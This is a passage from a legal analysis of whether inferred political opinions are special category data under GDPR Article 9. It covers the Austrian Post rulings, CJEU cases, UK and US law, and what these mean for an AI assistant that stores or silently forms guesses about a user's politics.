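In a separate Austrian case, a man sued over a rating that marked him as receptive to advertising from the right-wing Freedom Party. The country's Supreme Court held in 2021 that Article 9 is meant to protect people from discrimination, and that a presumed opinion can expose them to it as easily as a real one. For example, an employer who avoids supposed Freedom Party voters harms a Social Democrat who has been mislabelled as one. According to the law firm CMS, the court therefore treated the calculated affinity as special category data and found the processing unlawful without explicit consent.

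The Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted and extended this reasoning. It held that an indirect indication of an opinion is enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise it. It also counted low ratings, because rejecting a party or being indifferent to all of them is a political attitude too. Both courts considered the answer so clear that they did not need to ask the EU Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice has reached similar results on other kinds of data. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, and the Court held that publishing data that allows this deduction was processing of special category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, it said that the ban applies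 whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, in C-21/23, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data about the customer, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

These rulings make it likely that Article 9 can cover a mistaken or uncertain guess, but the deductions in them were much stronger than most guesses about politics. Knowing that a man has a husband makes his sexual orientation nearly certain, and none of the driver's demographic cues is close to being that reliable as evidence of her vote. If every fact with some statistical link to voting revealed a political opinion, Article 9 would cover nearly every postcode and date of birth.

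The Austrian Supreme Court avoided that result by accepting that data do not fall under Article 9 merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. The finished rating was unlawful, but the case did not concern the addresses and other ordinary facts behind it. The court left open whether using such facts to work out someone's politics is unlawful. Neither court set a minimum probability, so the test seems to be whether a company has turned its evidence into a statement about a person's politics. A company could not escape the rule by showing that its statements were barely more accurate than chance.

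### The fine and the claim for damages

The ban and the fine followed separate paths through the courts. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* and Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post* give these steps:

| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The data protection authority fines the company | €18 million |
| November 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court cancels the fine | None |
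| December 2024 | The same court decides again, after the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturns its first ruling | €16 million |
| June 2026 | The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sets the final amount | €13 million |

The Federal Administrative Court cancelled the fine on the same day it upheld the ban, so the cancellation did not mean it considered the ratings lawful. By the final ruling, the case covered about 2.2 million people. The fine works out at just under €6 per person, and part of it was for a different breach, using data on how often people received parcels.

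The company's data protection staff had reviewed the ratings before the company used them. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's summary of its final judgment, *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), they wrongly concluded that the ratings were not personal data and so never considered Article 9. The court still found gross negligence, but counted the review in the company's favour when it set the fine. An AI developer that decides its memory notes are "only predictions" would be making a similar mistake, with less excuse now that the court has ruled.

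The man who sued wanted €1,000 for the upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure that the rating had caused him. Austrian Post had sold other people's ratings but had not passed his on. In case C-300/21, the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what he had to prove. According to the Court's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage can be emotional and does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. Each country's law determines how to calculate compensation.

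The Court of Justice did not rule in that case on whether an inferred affinity is special category data, because the Austrian court had asked only about compensation. The legal blog Inforrm (2023) points out that the ruling also left unclear whether losing control of one's data counts as damage in itself. Awards may also be small. In December 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court ruled against Meta over its handling of personal data, including data that revealed political views, and SpaceDaily reports that the claimant received €500.

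### Political advertising and proposed changes to the GDPR

Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, adds stricter rules for online political advertising in the EU. Advertisers may use personal data to target political adverts only if they collected the data from the person and have that person's explicit, separate consent to political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using special category data. Consent can therefore make a political profile lawful under Article 9, but it doesn't make it lawful to use that profile to target these adverts. In Austria, a bill published by Parlament Österreich assigns supervision of targeting to the data protection authority and a parliamentary committee.

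An assistant's ordinary answer about the minimum wage is probably not political advertising, which the regulation largely defines as messages from political actors and paid or campaign messages designed to influence a vote or a law. The rules would matter if a party paid for its message to appear in the answer, or ran its own assistant during a campaign. Another EU law, the AI Act, bans systems that infer individuals' political opinions from biometric data. This ban could affect a voice assistant that guessed a user's politics from her voice, but not one that guessed from a dialect word such as "nowt" in a typed message.

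In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 mostly to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have removed much of the protection that C-184/20 and the Austrian courts had recognised. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal. Instead it proposed an exception for special category data that remain in an AI system even though the developer has taken steps to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them in its output.

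That exception is meant for personal data that happens to remain in the training text, such as a stranger's party membership. It would be a poor defence if an assistant deliberately guessed its users' politics. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before any of this can become law.

### The United Kingdom

The driver lives in England, where the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR applies. It kept Article 9, but British courts may take Court of Justice rulings made after 2020, including C-184/20, into account without having to follow them. According to Inforrm, British courts would probably agree with C-300/21 on compensation, because the UK Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Lloyd v Google*. In 2025 the Court of Appeal did hold, in *Farley v Paymaster*, that claims for data protection breaches need not reach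 a threshold of seriousness.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gives more weight to purpose in its guidance than the Austrian courts did. Under that guidance, an educated guess about someone is not normally special category data, even if the guess is right. It becomes special category data, whatever the level of statistical confidence, if the organisation sets out to make the inference or intends to treat people differently because of it. An assistant designed to adapt its answers to a user's likely politics would seem to meet both conditions.

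British law also lets registered political parties process people's political opinions for campaigning without their consent, within limits. The Labour Party can therefore record that the driver probably votes Labour, but an AI company would need another justification to do the same.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most state privacy laws protect political opinions less than religious beliefs. California, Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas list ethnic origin and religious beliefs as sensitive data, but not political opinions. California also lists union membership, so a record of a Californian's church or union would be sensitive data, but a note calling her a Democrat would not. One likely reason is that party membership is less private in America, where many states register voters by party and let campaigns obtain the lists.

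These laws leave political opinions off their lists of sensitive traits even though they do cover inferences. Colorado's rules cover inferences about traits on its list, such as religion. California treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone, and in 2022 its attorney general concluded that people have a right to see them. A Californian could therefore ask an AI company covered by the law whether it had recorded a guess about her party, but the company would not have needed her consent to make the guess.

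Federal regulators can also act against unfair business practices. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, including political activities, that it had derived from people's locations. The case ended in a settlement and concerned the sale of data to others, so it is of little use for judging a company that uses a guess about a customer's politics only to answer that customer.

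### What this means for an assistant's guesses

A memory profile that reads "Labour supporter" is the closest equivalent to an Austrian Post rating. It is a lasting statement about an identifiable person's politics, and the software uses it to treat that person differently. In the EU, the company would probably need the person's explicit consent, which accepting general terms of service would not normally provide. Not selling the profile might not protect the company, since the Supreme Court found the rating of the man who sued Austrian Post unlawful even though nobody had bought it.

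A note that reads "retired bus driver, former mining town" is different because it supports only vague political conclusions. It would be closer to falling under Article 9 if the developer kept it to estimate her vote, but the Austrian Supreme Court left that question open.

Article 9 covers both stated and inferred politics, which the middle view treats differently. A note such as "Said in March that she voted Labour in 1997" reveals a political opinion more plainly than a guess does. It is unclear whether typing such a remark into a chat counts as explicit consent, and a user's consent to its use in one answer may not cover storing it for later ones. Controls that let her delete the note are useful, but they do not amount to prior consent.

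A guess that exists only in the model's activations during a reply is much harder to classify. The general patterns a model has learned about mining towns are probably not personal data about a particular user. PPC Land reports that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof reached the same conclusion in June 2026 about economic statistics a credit agency used in its scores. But once the model applies such a pattern to a logged-in user, the result does concern that user, and the GDPR sets no minimum time that data must exist to count as personal data.

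It is less clear that the activations reveal anything, because an average outsider would see thousands of numbers and even a researcher's probe recovers only an uncertain estimate. But if the guess leads the assistant to move the evidence on job losses to the last line, the assistant treats her differently because of a presumed opinion, which is close to the harm that concerned the Austrian courts. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on Meta and the Austrian ruling of December 2025 both weaken a developer's possible defence that the model formed the guess by accident. According to *Austrian Supreme Court*, published by noyb, the campaign group that backed the case, Meta has to comply with Article 9 even if it does not use sensitive data intentionally.

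No court appears to have decided whether either kind of guess by a chatbot breaches Article 9. A case about a stored note would be fairly easy to bring, because the user could request a copy of her data and show it to a judge. With a silent guess, she would have nothing to request once the reply was finished. Even if she could prove that the model had made one, under C-300/21 she would have to show that it had caused her some harm, without knowing what the assistant would otherwise have told her.
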